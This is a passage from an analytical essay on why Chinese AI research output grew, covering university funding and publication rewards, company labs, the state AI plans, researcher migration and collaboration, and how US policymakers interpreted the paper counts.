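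Microsoft Research Asia probably influenced Chinese AI most through the people who left. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China* (2019) lists Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the founders of several billion-dollar start-ups among the lab's former staff. By 2023 the lab had more than 5,000 alumni, according to MacroPolo's *The Chinese Talent Behind Your Favorite Generative AI Product* (2023). All four researchers who developed ResNet had left by 2019. Kaiming He went to Facebook, Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined the face recognition company Megvii, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, the self-driving company behind the winning ImageNet entry of 2017.

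MacroPolo argues that China's AI industry would have developed much later without the laboratory. This is plausible for the companies, since so many of their leaders had worked there, but it doesn't explain the paper counts well. Researchers in China published about 20,000 papers on neural networks between 2000 and 2009, and a laboratory of at most a few hundred people could have written only a small part of them.

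### University budgets

China's total spending on research and development rose from $5.2 billion in 1995 to $177.7 billion in 2013, according to Quan and colleagues. Over the same period, the number of its papers in Web of Science rose from 13,134 to 232,070. Spending therefore grew by about 22 percent a year and papers by about 17 percent, though the spending figures don't seem to be adjusted for inflation.

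The government gave most university funding to a small group of institutions. Project 211, which began in 1995, eventually included 116 universities, which received 70 percent of national research funding and supervised 80 percent of doctoral students. Project 985, announced in 1998, gave extra money to 39 of them. The average annual budget of a university in these projects rose from $24 million in 2002 to $113 million in 2015. Other universities had about a twelfth as much on average, but their budgets grew just as quickly.

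This may explain why AI research spread beyond the most famous universities. In *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, AAAI's president, Subbarao Kambhampati, recalls that the Chinese researchers he first met at international conferences usually came from Tsinghua or Peking University. By 2017 he was seeing papers from all over the country. Even the two leading universities still had few papers at NIPS, however. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports six accepted papers from Tsinghua and four from Peking, when the conference was accepting more than 500 a year.

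The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of research institutes, was the other large public employer of AI researchers. One of its spin-offs, Cambricon, designed an AI processor that Huawei put in its phones. But New America judged that by 2018 the academy's facilities no longer matched those of the big internet companies.

### Publication targets and cash rewards

Chinese universities also gave their staff strong reasons to publish. According to *The End of Publish or Perish* (Li, 2020), paper counts and similar measures have been the main criteria for funding, promotion and university rankings since the late 1990s. Many institutions set high quotas and paid cash for papers. The physics department at Nanjing University started the payments around 1990, paying $25 per paper in an indexed journal. Nanjing then published more indexed papers than any other Chinese university for seven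 years in a row, and others copied its rules.

Quan and colleagues collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities, covering 1999 to 2016. Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, and usually only the first author could claim one. Most universities set the amount by the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations its recent articles receive) or by a ranking based on it. In 2016 the average reward for an article in PLOS One, a large general science journal, was $1,661 at an ordinary university and $401 at a Project 985 university. An average professor earned about $8,600 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, so even the smaller rewards were worth having.

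The rewards produced some strange behaviour. A professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal, mostly by finding new crystal structures and reporting them in the same way. He collected more than half of the reward money his university paid out between 2004 and 2009.

Leading universities gradually stopped paying researchers simply to publish more papers. In 2002 Zhejiang University paid at least $525 for a paper in any of the nine journals that Quan and colleagues used as examples. By 2015 it paid nothing for papers in five of them, but it had raised its reward for a paper in Nature or Science from $6,000 to $45,000. China's share of highly cited AI papers was rising at the same time, though this doesn't show that one change caused the other.

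Quan and colleagues write that the rewards led to a "radical increase" in Chinese publications, but acknowledge that they didn't test for a correlation between rewards and output. A later policy change gives a rough test. In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers and to stop promoting people solely for their number of papers or citations, as Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports. Futao Huang, a researcher on higher education at Hiroshima University, thought China's output in indexed journals might fall, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of Chinese AI articles more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Some universities may have ignored the order, but cash rewards were probably not essential to the growth by then.

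The rewards were also poorly suited to AI research. Conference proceedings generally have no impact factor, so under many of these policies a NIPS paper may have earned its author less than a paper in a mediocre journal. If so, the rewards did more to raise China's count of journal articles than its presence at the leading conferences. The data for 2016 and 2017 roughly fit this pattern.

### Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba

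Baidu was using deep learning before AlexNet made it famous. Yang and Yu write in *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL* that its researchers had been developing the technology since July 2012 for products such as voice search, image search and advertising. In 2013 the company founded its Institute of Deep Learning, the first of its kind in China. That April, The Register (2013) reported that Kai Yu, who led the work, was in Cupertino, California, to hire the first researcher for an American branch.

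Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team, joined Baidu in May 2014 to run all of its research. He was in charge of a new laboratory in Silicon Valley and two in Beijing, one for deep learning and one for large-scale data analysis. Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the Silicon Valley laboratory and a development office on the same floor. MIT Technology Review reported that Ng wanted to hire 70 researchers and engineers for the laboratory by the end of 2015. *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) gives a figure of 200 employees, which probably includes the development office.

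Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had its own AI laboratory by early 2017 and also paid for university research. It funded scholarships for students in Qiang Yang's laboratory at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and gave them access to large amounts of WeChat data. In return, Tencent saw new research early, and some of the students later went to work there. Few organisations had comparable records of what people did on their phones, so the laboratory couldn't easily have bought similar data with a government grant.

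Alibaba's main research organisation, the DAMO Academy, came too late to affect the papers of 2013 to 2017. By early 2018 the company had begun a planned $15 billion investment, with laboratories in seven cities from Hangzhou to Tel Aviv, under its chief technology officer, Jeff Zhang.

All three companies published much less than their American rivals. Plaintext Group, an American technology policy initiative, counted papers at five leading conferences, mostly from the 2010s. Google and Microsoft had each contributed to well over 750, and the three Chinese companies together to far fewer. Microsoft's total presumably includes papers from Beijing, so part of the American lead may have come from researchers in China. Plaintext's preferred explanation is that companies with hundreds of millions of app users gained more from applying AI than from inventing it. In 2019 Tencent and Alibaba spent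 less than 5 percent of their revenue on research and development, while Google, Microsoft and Facebook each spent more than 10 percent.

### SenseTime, Megvii and the demand for face recognition

Megvii and SenseTime published a great deal for their size. Around 2020 they had an estimated 1,000 to 3,000 employees each, compared with more than 50,000 at each of the internet giants. Megvii's founders, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, met in an elite computer science class at Tsinghua. KrASIA's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus* reports that Yin had also worked on face recognition as an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. SenseTime grew out of a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong led by Tang Xiao'ou, another alumnus of the Microsoft laboratory.

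SenseTime's research depended heavily on universities. Plaintext Group found that from 2013 to 2019 the company published 119 papers at the leading conferences with other institutions and only 10 alone. Many came from joint laboratories, including one with the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Full counting therefore also credits most of SenseTime's papers to another institution.

Both companies specialised in computer vision, and the police were important customers. China's Ministry of Public Security was introducing face recognition across the country by 2017. KrASIA's *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors* mentions a former SenseTime employee who worked on China's first police system for recognising moving faces. There was commercial demand too. For example, an app from Meitu used SenseTime's technology to slim faces in photographs. Megvii received 63.3 million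 yuan in government grants in 2017, equal to a fifth of its revenue that year.

Demand for face recognition helps explain why China's highly cited papers were so often about vision and surveillance. As a large customer for the technology, the state influenced research even without an AI plan.

### From the action plan of 2016 to the State Council plan

Until the mid-2010s, public money for AI came mostly through general science programmes, such as the 863 Program for applied research and the 973 Program for basic research. The 13th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2016, kept science funding a priority. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a three-year action plan for AI, which aimed to develop a basic AI industry and world-class AI companies. A national engineering laboratory for deep learning followed in Beijing in 2017,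 with Baidu as a partner.

The government published its best-known plan on 20 July 2017. China's State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has three stages:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and technology | Level with the world's most advanced | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation |
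| Core AI industry (yuan) | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries (yuan) | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control security risks | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The first target for the core industry was worth about $24 billion at the exchange rate of early 2018. None of the three stages includes a target for the number of papers. China's State Council said that China already ranked second in the world for papers, although most counts of AI papers put it level with the United States or ahead. The council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

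The Ministry of Science and Technology then set up an office with 15 other agencies to carry out the plan. In November 2017 the government named a "national team" of companies, with Baidu responsible for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech recognition. New America points out that none of these projects was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. Local governments also offered money, including 200 million yuan a year from a development zone in Wuhan.

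### Did the plans cause the rise?

The AI plans of 2016 and 2017 came too late to have caused most of the rise. According to Cady and Etzioni, China's surge in AI papers began around 2001 and peaked in 2010.

| Date | Policy or institution | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | First cash rewards for papers | |
| 1995–1998 | Projects 211 and 985, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | |
| About 2001 | | China's surge begins |
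| 2006 | | China passes the US, in Cady and Etzioni's count |
| 2010 | | The surge peaks |
| 2013 | Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning | China passes the US in deep learning |
| May 2016 | AI action plan | |
| July 2017 | State Council plan | |

The action plan might have influenced some papers published in 2017, but the State Council plan can have had almost no effect on papers before 2018, because research takes months to fund, carry out and publish. New America describes the government as "riding a wave" of private development, and estimates that companies were spending more on AI research than the state was. The estimate is uncertain because the government doesn't publish its total spending on AI research. New America's description fits the industry better than the papers, most of which came from state-funded universities.

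A defender of state planning could therefore reply that the important decisions came earlier. Project 211 began about six years before the surge and Project 985 about three, long enough to hire staff and train doctoral students. Quotas and cash rewards spread during the same years. I find no comparable change in private research that early, because Baidu was only founded in 2000.

General funding doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because AI papers seem to have grown faster than Chinese science as a whole at first and more slowly later. In the RAND count by Ish and colleagues, China's AI papers grew by 34 percent a year until 2008, about twice the rate for Chinese papers in all fields between 1995 and 2013. After 2008 they grew by only 7.5 percent a year. China's papers in Science Citation Index journals rose from about 120,000 in 2009 to 450,000 in 2019, according to Nature Index,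 or 14 percent a year. These comparisons are rough because the databases differ and the conference glut distorts the AI figures.

The surge in deep learning is even harder to explain by funding, because much of it came from researchers who switched from other topics. China already had many people working on neural networks, and Baidu and the face recognition companies gave students a good reason to choose the subject. Most likely, two decades of general science funding produced the researchers, and free software and demand from companies then drew them to deep learning.

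The state plans may have done more for the growth that followed. Most of China's present lead in AI papers dates from the 2020s, which fits the timing of a plan issued in 2017. But universities and companies were also expanding for their own reasons, and nobody has separated the effect of the plan from the effect of that expansion.

### The same institutions in 2026

Tsinghua and Peking universities have become more important since 2017 and are now among the largest contributors to NeurIPS and ICLR. Alibaba has become a leading developer of language models through its Qwen team.

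Microsoft's laboratory has lost some of its importance. Reuters reported in August 2026 (*Microsoft retreats in China*, The Standard) that Microsoft had considered closing it but decided instead to move some of its best people abroad. The laboratory has opened branches in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 leading engineers in China transfers to the United States or one of three other Western countries, but only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and companies instead. The laboratory's alumni now include senior staff at DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of language models.

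Former SenseTime employees have also founded other companies. One, who had led a team of 100 people working on large general-purpose models, started the AI company Vivix in early 2025 and quickly attracted investors.

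## Where the researchers trained, worked and collaborated

When researchers are counted by affiliation, a Tsinghua graduate who moves to Stanford no longer counts toward China's total. China's share of authors at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, was about three times as high by origin as by affiliation. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) covers the 3,824 authors at NeurIPS in 2018, of whom 1,087 had Chinese surnames. The think tank looked up a random sample of 69 of these and judged their origin by where they had gone to university or, if it could find out, to high school.

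| Rule, applied to NeurIPS 2018 | Authors | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Chinese surname | 1,087 | 28 percent |
| Comes from China | about 955 | 25 percent |
| Comes from China and works at a Chinese institution | about 315 | 8 percent |

Fifty-nine percent of the researchers from China were at American institutions. The sample included only about 60 people from China, so that figure could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low. MacroPolo also assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as working at an American institution, which lowers the last row a little.

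The gap was even wider among the roughly 1 percent of submissions chosen for oral presentation. In 2018, these papers had 113 authors. Ten came from China, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. In Jeffrey Ding's analysis of the 2017 oral papers, which MacroPolo cites, 14 percent of authors were of Chinese origin and 1 percent worked at Chinese institutions. Emigration therefore partly explains China's small presence at NIPS in the mid-2010s. Even people who took their doctorates in China often left. MacroPolo's *The Talent* reports that nearly half of the doctoral students at Chinese universities who won Microsoft Research Asia fellowships in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas.

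The same problem affects counts for science as a whole. In *Bigger Than You Thought*, Xie and Freeman (2019) also counted papers by Chinese researchers abroad and papers in Chinese-language journals. They estimated China's contribution to world science in 2016 at 36 percent, about twice its share when papers are counted by author address.

### The 43 percent claim

In December 2017 Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing, which it disbanded two years later. Fei-Fei Li, then the chief scientist of Google AI, wrote in the announcement, *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017), that Chinese authors had "contributed 43 percent of all content in the top 100 AI journals in 2015", but gave no source.

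The number probably comes from the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in a World Economic Forum article, *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence*, that 43 percent of the top AI papers in 2015 had at least one Chinese author, wherever that author worked. Lee gave more exact figures in a talk at MIT in November 2017, which his firm Sinovation Ventures published in Chinese: from 2006 to 2015, the share of top papers with Chinese authors rose from 23.2 to 42.8 percent, and these papers' share of citations rose from 25.5 to 55.8 percent.

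The Chinese text calls these authors *huaren*, a word for ethnic Chinese people anywhere, including citizens of other countries. Neither Lee nor Li explained how anyone had identified them. Databases don't record ethnicity, so whoever did the count probably relied on names. A count by name would include Chinese Americans and Singaporeans as well as the many researchers from China working in the United States. MacroPolo's estimates imply that about one in eight authors with a Chinese surname at NeurIPS in 2018 did not come from China.

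The claim also changed between Lee, who counted papers with at least one Chinese author, and Li, who described a share of the content. These measures can differ widely. If every paper had four authors, each with an independent 13 percent chance of being Chinese, about 43 percent of papers would have at least one Chinese author. But Chinese researchers often write papers together, so their actual share of authors was probably higher than 13 percent, though it must have been well below 43 percent unless papers with Chinese authors had unusually long author lists.

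The 43 percent figure counts papers with at least one Chinese author, so it doesn't measure how much of the best AI research came from institutions in China. Hung's count by affiliation gives China 17 percent of all AI papers in 2015. The increase since 2006 is more informative than the level, because the same counting rule presumably applied in both years. But if author lists were getting longer, that alone would have raised the share.

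### The Global AI Talent Tracker

MacroPolo (2020) ran a larger study, the Global AI Talent Tracker, which used career histories instead of guesses from surnames. Its researchers randomly sampled 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They recorded where each person earned a first degree, went to graduate school and worked. Like most origin counts, the tracker assigns origin by the country of the first degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American.

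*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. China was the largest source of authors, with 29 percent, compared with 20 percent for the United States. But only 11 percent of the authors worked in China, while 59 percent worked at American institutions. Of the researchers who earned their first degrees in China, 56 percent were in the United States and 37 percent in China.

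MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with 867 authors from NeurIPS 2022. Together with earlier counts, including one for 2009 in MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, it gives a rough series:

| NeurIPS | Authors from China | Authors working at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14 percent | No figure |
| 2018 | 25 percent | About 8 percent |
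| 2019 | 29 percent | 11 percent |
| 2022 | 47 percent | 28 percent |

Both Chinese shares rose by 17 or 18 percentage points from 2019 to 2022, which is too much to be due to sampling error. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 points for each year, so a difference of about 10 points between the two years could be chance.

Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 study doesn't report what proportion of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China. The published shares imply an upper limit of 28/47, or about 60 percent, which would be the proportion if everyone working in China was also from China. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38 percent, and the published figure is 37, so the 2022 limit is probably close to the actual proportion.

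China's share of all authors rose from 11 to 28 percent. If the proportion of Chinese-origin authors working in China had stayed at 37 percent, the growth in their number would have raised that share to about 17 percent. The rest of the increase came from a larger proportion of them working in China.

The number of Chinese researchers working abroad also grew, though much more slowly than the number working in China, so it does not follow that the United States was losing the ones it had. On the same assumption, people from China working outside China made up 18 percent of all authors in 2019 and 19 percent in 2022, and the conference almost doubled in size in between.

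India, like China, was keeping more of its researchers. Almost all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. Among leading researchers of all origins, the proportion working in a foreign country fell from 55 to 42 percent. The pandemic may explain some of this, since it made moving abroad much harder between the two surveys.

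### Who stayed in the United States

Chinese researchers had good reasons to leave the United States after 2019. The US government had begun restricting student visas in 2018, and prosecutors had brought a series of cases against Chinese scientists, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the government. Jobs in cutting-edge research had also become much easier to find in China.

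Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. (The published percentages imply a number closer to 110, perhaps because MacroPolo couldn't find every author's first degree.) By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

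With a sample of 100, the true proportion could be from about 79 to 92 percent. That range includes the historical rate at which Chinese doctoral students have stayed in the United States long term, roughly 90 percent, so Sheehan and Zhuang's data show no clear sign of an exodus from this group.

Some departures mattered much more than others, which a head count does not show. After a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Yang Zhilin returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Of the other nine who returned, one also founded a company, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities.

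The sample includes only researchers who were already in the United States in 2019, so it provides no evidence about people who never left China. It leaves out the 70 or so researchers in the original study who had Chinese first degrees and worked in China, and everyone who has entered the field since. Suppose 60 of every 100 top Chinese graduates once went to America and 54 of them stayed. If only 30 now go and 27 stay, the proportion staying is still 90 percent, but America ends up with half as many researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang think something like this may be happening, and the 2022 Tracker suggests they are right about the direction.

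### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, surprised investors and American AI companies in January 2025 with R1, a language model that reasons through problems step by step. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used affiliations recorded in the OpenAlex database to trace the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55 percent) had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

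An update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 people, with nearly the same result. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. This was true of only ten of the 31 people who contributed to every paper. The core of the team therefore seems to have had more foreign experience than the rest, unless OpenAlex lacks records for many of the core members.

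The 2025 study lists 15 DeepSeek authors as currently working in the United States, including at Boston Children's Hospital and a health company. OpenAlex has probably confused some of them with other people of the same name. Such mistakes mostly add foreign affiliations to careers that had none, so the true proportion trained entirely in China may be higher than 55 percent. They could also exaggerate the core team's experience abroad.

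The paper on V3, the model underlying R1, lists 197 authors, but about a quarter of them worked in data annotation, business or compliance rather than research. There is little reason to expect them to have studied abroad.

In 2017, according to Ding, Chinese institutions employed 1 percent of authors who had oral papers at NIPS. Eight years later, a company whose staff had mostly trained in China was competing with the leading American laboratories.

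Zegart and Johnston also conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, but DeepSeek's staff are poor evidence for this. Anyone who studied in America and stayed there is unlikely to write papers for a company in Hangzhou, so the American-trained researchers in a sample of DeepSeek authors will mostly be people who went back, whatever the overall rate of return. The Carnegie sample has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who had returned before 2019. But it starts with people in the United States and follows them forward, so it is a much better guide to how many leave.

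### Joint papers

Researchers in the two countries also wrote papers together, and CSET found that this joint work made up 24 percent of both countries' highly cited AI papers in 2019. According to Caixin Global, an Elsevier report nevertheless described China's AI researchers as "relatively isolated", and at an event for the report in January 2019, Sun Zhenan of the Institute of Automation called for more effort to integrate into international academic circles.

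The technology magazine WIRED counted joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and arrived at about 3 percent. Set beside CSET's 24 percent, this looks like a collapse, but the two percentages have different denominators and cover different kinds of paper:

| Count | Which papers | Joint papers as a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Top 5 percent by citations, 2019 | Each country's papers | 24 percent |
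| Cady and Etzioni | All AI papers through 2018 | Either country's papers | About 5.5 percent |
| WIRED | NeurIPS 2025 | All countries' papers | About 3 percent |

CSET's figure can be converted to WIRED's denominator. The two countries had about the same number of highly cited papers in 2019. If each had 100, and 24 of those were joint papers, they had 176 different papers between them. CSET puts their combined share of the world's highly cited AI research at about 65 percent, so the world total would be about 271 papers. The 24 joint papers would be 9 percent of that total. After this conversion, the fall is from 9 percent to 3 percent.

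Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of papers. Cady and Etzioni included AI papers of every quality, and their figure is less than a quarter of CSET's. Their data go back decades, which probably lowers their figure, but international papers are also overrepresented among highly cited papers. At NeurIPS in 2025, about 41 percent of lead authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, so WIRED's 3 percent of all papers would be roughly 7 percent of China's papers and 8 percent of America's. Those shares are slightly higher than Cady and Etzioni's 5.5 percent but about two thirds lower than CSET's figure, so whether collaboration has risen or fallen depends on which earlier figure is used.

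A decline is easier to establish from one database over many years. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration in 2017–2021 and call 2022–2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation". If they are right, collaboration was still growing when China's State Council published its AI plan, and it remained high for several years while relations between the governments worsened. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also reports that the share of joint Chinese and American publications has been declining, but its source is Marina Zhang, the lead author of the same study.

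The pattern extends beyond AI. Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?* cites data from the analytics company Clarivate showing that only 20 percent of Chinese papers in all fields published in 2023 had a foreign coauthor, the lowest proportion in a decade.

The number of joint papers can hold steady or even rise while their share falls. Both countries' output grew so fast between 2019 and 2024 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data that a constant number of joint papers would have fallen by 54 percent as a share of China's output and by 26 percent as a share of America's. Some of the decline is therefore to be expected when a research community more than doubles in size and its members have many more colleagues at home to work with.

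### Reading each other's work

In the mid-2010s, Andrew Ng pointed out in *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* that researchers in China read English-language work, while English-speaking researchers rarely read work in Chinese.

The size of this advantage depends on how much valuable work appeared only in Chinese. Nobody has shown how many of the thousands of Chinese-language papers on machine learning contained ideas that weren't available in English. Chinese researchers had strong reasons to send their best work to international conferences, so the most useful untranslated material may have been informal, such as the conference write-ups that Ng saw circulating.

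Personal contacts may explain why foreigners cited Chinese papers so little better than language does, since language did not account for the home bias that Qiu and colleagues measured. The Elsevier report that described Chinese AI researchers as isolated also noted that they moved little between countries, and people who have never worked abroad have fewer foreign colleagues who know their research.

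By 2025, Americans had a practical reason to follow Chinese work. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many American start-ups were building products on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, often because the models performed well for their cost.

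## How governments read the figures and whether they predicted competition

### One chart, several headlines

The White House published its charts of deep learning papers on 12 October 2016, and The Washington Post covered them the next day in Fung's *China has now eclipsed us in AI research* (2016). The headline omitted that the charts covered only deep learning and measured only the number of papers. Fung's text was more careful on both points, but it used a very weak test of quality, calling the quality of Chinese research "striking" because China also led in papers with at least one citation.

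The reprint, South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, had a more accurate headline, but the line below it described China as edging ahead in a race to become the top world power in AI. A month later Hutt wrote on the World Economic Forum's website that China was now the world leader in deep learning research, although its lead was roughly 90 articles a year. Kai-Fu Lee shared Fung's story on social media under a heading that said China's AI research led the world.

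Fung also argued that the lead mattered because a country that was ahead in AI would be in a better position to set international norms for its safe use, and that the United States could suffer if China dictated them. This argument brought paper counts into a debate about national power, although they are not evidence of who will set those norms.

### The investment debate of 2017

In June 2017 Senator John Cornyn of Texas proposed letting the US government examine, and possibly undo, more Chinese investments in American technology companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, already reviewed foreign takeovers. Cornyn worried about small stakes in start-ups and cited an unreleased Pentagon report. Reuters' *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017) describes AI and machine learning as a particular concern.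 Investors based in China had taken part in 641 American technology deals worth $19 billion since 2012, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on the Chinese military's plans for AI.

Publication figures soon entered the debate. New America's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017) reproduces part of a Wired article that cited the White House finding and added that the gap was widening. The military analyst Peter Singer says in the article that the proposed law wouldn't stop China from working successfully on AI. Defense One's *What's the 'Risk' in China's Investments in US Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) reports that the 2017 AAAI conference accepted 189 papers from the United States and 172 from China. It argues that Chinese expertise was growing much faster than Chinese investment, and that a law about start-up funding could not change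 this.

A supporter of the bill could cite the same numbers as a sign that the United States was helping a rival catch up. An opponent could reply that China had nearly caught up already and didn't need American start-ups. Paper counts can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure how much researchers in China had learned from the companies that Chinese investors partly owned.

Several critics thought the bill targeted the wrong problem. A former White House official told Defense One that the real risks came from what China might do with AI in areas such as health care and cybersecurity, and that restricting early investment would have "literally zero impact" on them. A former Pentagon official suggested granting a green card with every new doctorate instead, because Chinese AI students wanted to stay in Silicon Valley. He seems to have been right about the students, since most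 of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed in the United States.

Kania's *Beyond CFIUS* (2017) took a middle position. She supported updating the review process but thought that knowledge, data and talent crossed borders too easily for investment reviews or export controls to contain. She therefore recommended concentrating on critical components such as specialised machine learning chips, which is close to what the US government did five years later.

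The article also puts 43 percent of the world's trained AI scientists in China, which looks like a garbled version of the claim that 43 percent of top AI papers had at least one Chinese author. A year later, in *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership* (2018), Kania told a congressional committee that China had 8.9 percent of the world's AI talent and the United States 13.9 percent.

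Congress passed Cornyn's bill in August 2018.

### Military analysts

Analysts who wrote for the Pentagon and Congress used the White House chart alongside other evidence. In *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies*, Scharre (2018) told a House subcommittee that since 2014 China had published more deep learning papers than the United States, and more that were cited. He cautioned that quantity isn't the same as quality, but also pointed to China's ImageNet wins and its near-parity at AAAI. He ranked China second to the United States overall. Kania used the same evidence with the same caveat in *Battlefield Singularity*, and concluded that the US military must recognise China's military as a true peer competitor.

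That conclusion depends mostly on how easily each country could move commercial AI into its armed forces, rather than on paper counts. Both analysts argued that China could do this more easily than the United States, through a national policy of "military-civil fusion" that connects companies, universities and the military. The Pentagon had trouble working with Silicon Valley. If the analysts were right, China could have gained a military advantage even with fewer papers than the United States. More papers would not have helped it much without that easier transfer.

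The figures were sometimes cited without their caveats. In her 2018 testimony, Kania said that China's AI publications had become the world's most cited as early as 2013. Her two sources were a Chinese newspaper's account of a Chinese report and the White House plan, which counted papers cited at least once and did not measure which country's papers were cited most. By Elsevier and Nikkei's count, China did not overtake the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers until 2019. In a footnote to the same testimony, Kania warned that China was not "winning" in AI and that talk of a race was neither accurate nor constructive.

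### Eric Schmidt's three dates

On 1 November 2017, Eric Schmidt made the best-known forecast in the debate. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He said China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

The transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was summarising the State Council plan and immediately added that the dates were the Chinese government's. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 date as his own prediction. Military Times' *China on path to eclipse US with AI, warns Google head* (2017) made clear that he was describing the plan, but also reported that he thought Beijing was on track.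 Schmidt's summary overstated the plan, which for 2025 promised major breakthroughs and a world lead in some technologies, not a general lead over the United States.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two countries would "possibly" be level by the end. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then.

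His evidence was that Chinese programmers won many international coding contests and that China's leading computer scientists had all gone to Wuzhen that spring to watch AlphaGo play. He did not mention publication counts. He wanted more public research money and easier immigration for scientists, and said he wanted some of those scientists to work for Google. He also said he didn't care whether fear or leadership got the country to act, which is a reason to read the speech as advocacy as much as forecasting.

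### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

Schmidt compared the situation to 1957, when the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite shocked the United States into founding NASA and spending heavily on science. Many writers thought China had already had such a shock in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China.

The main evidence comes from two professors who had advised on the State Council plan and spoke anonymously to The New York Times. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* recounts their description of "a sort of Sputnik moment" that prepared the way for new funds. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI when a Western machine* reports more mildly that the defeats played a role in the plan. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) also cites the interview. These three accounts are not independent, since they all rely on the same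 two professors.

There is separate evidence that the Chinese military took notice of AlphaGo. Kania found that its victory led to high-level seminars, and that influential strategists saw it as proof that AI could help commanders make decisions in war. The government was also sensitive about the subject. In May 2017, the authorities made a last-minute decision to block live video of AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, China's best player.

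The dates don't fit well with the story that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo prompted China's push into AI. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was already calling for a national "China Brain" project in 2015, and a state industrial plan from May of that year covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. The government's three-year AI action plan came out two months after the match, and the four agencies behind it probably needed longer than that to agree on it. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced 15 large science projects for 2030, but it didn't add AI to the list until February 2017.

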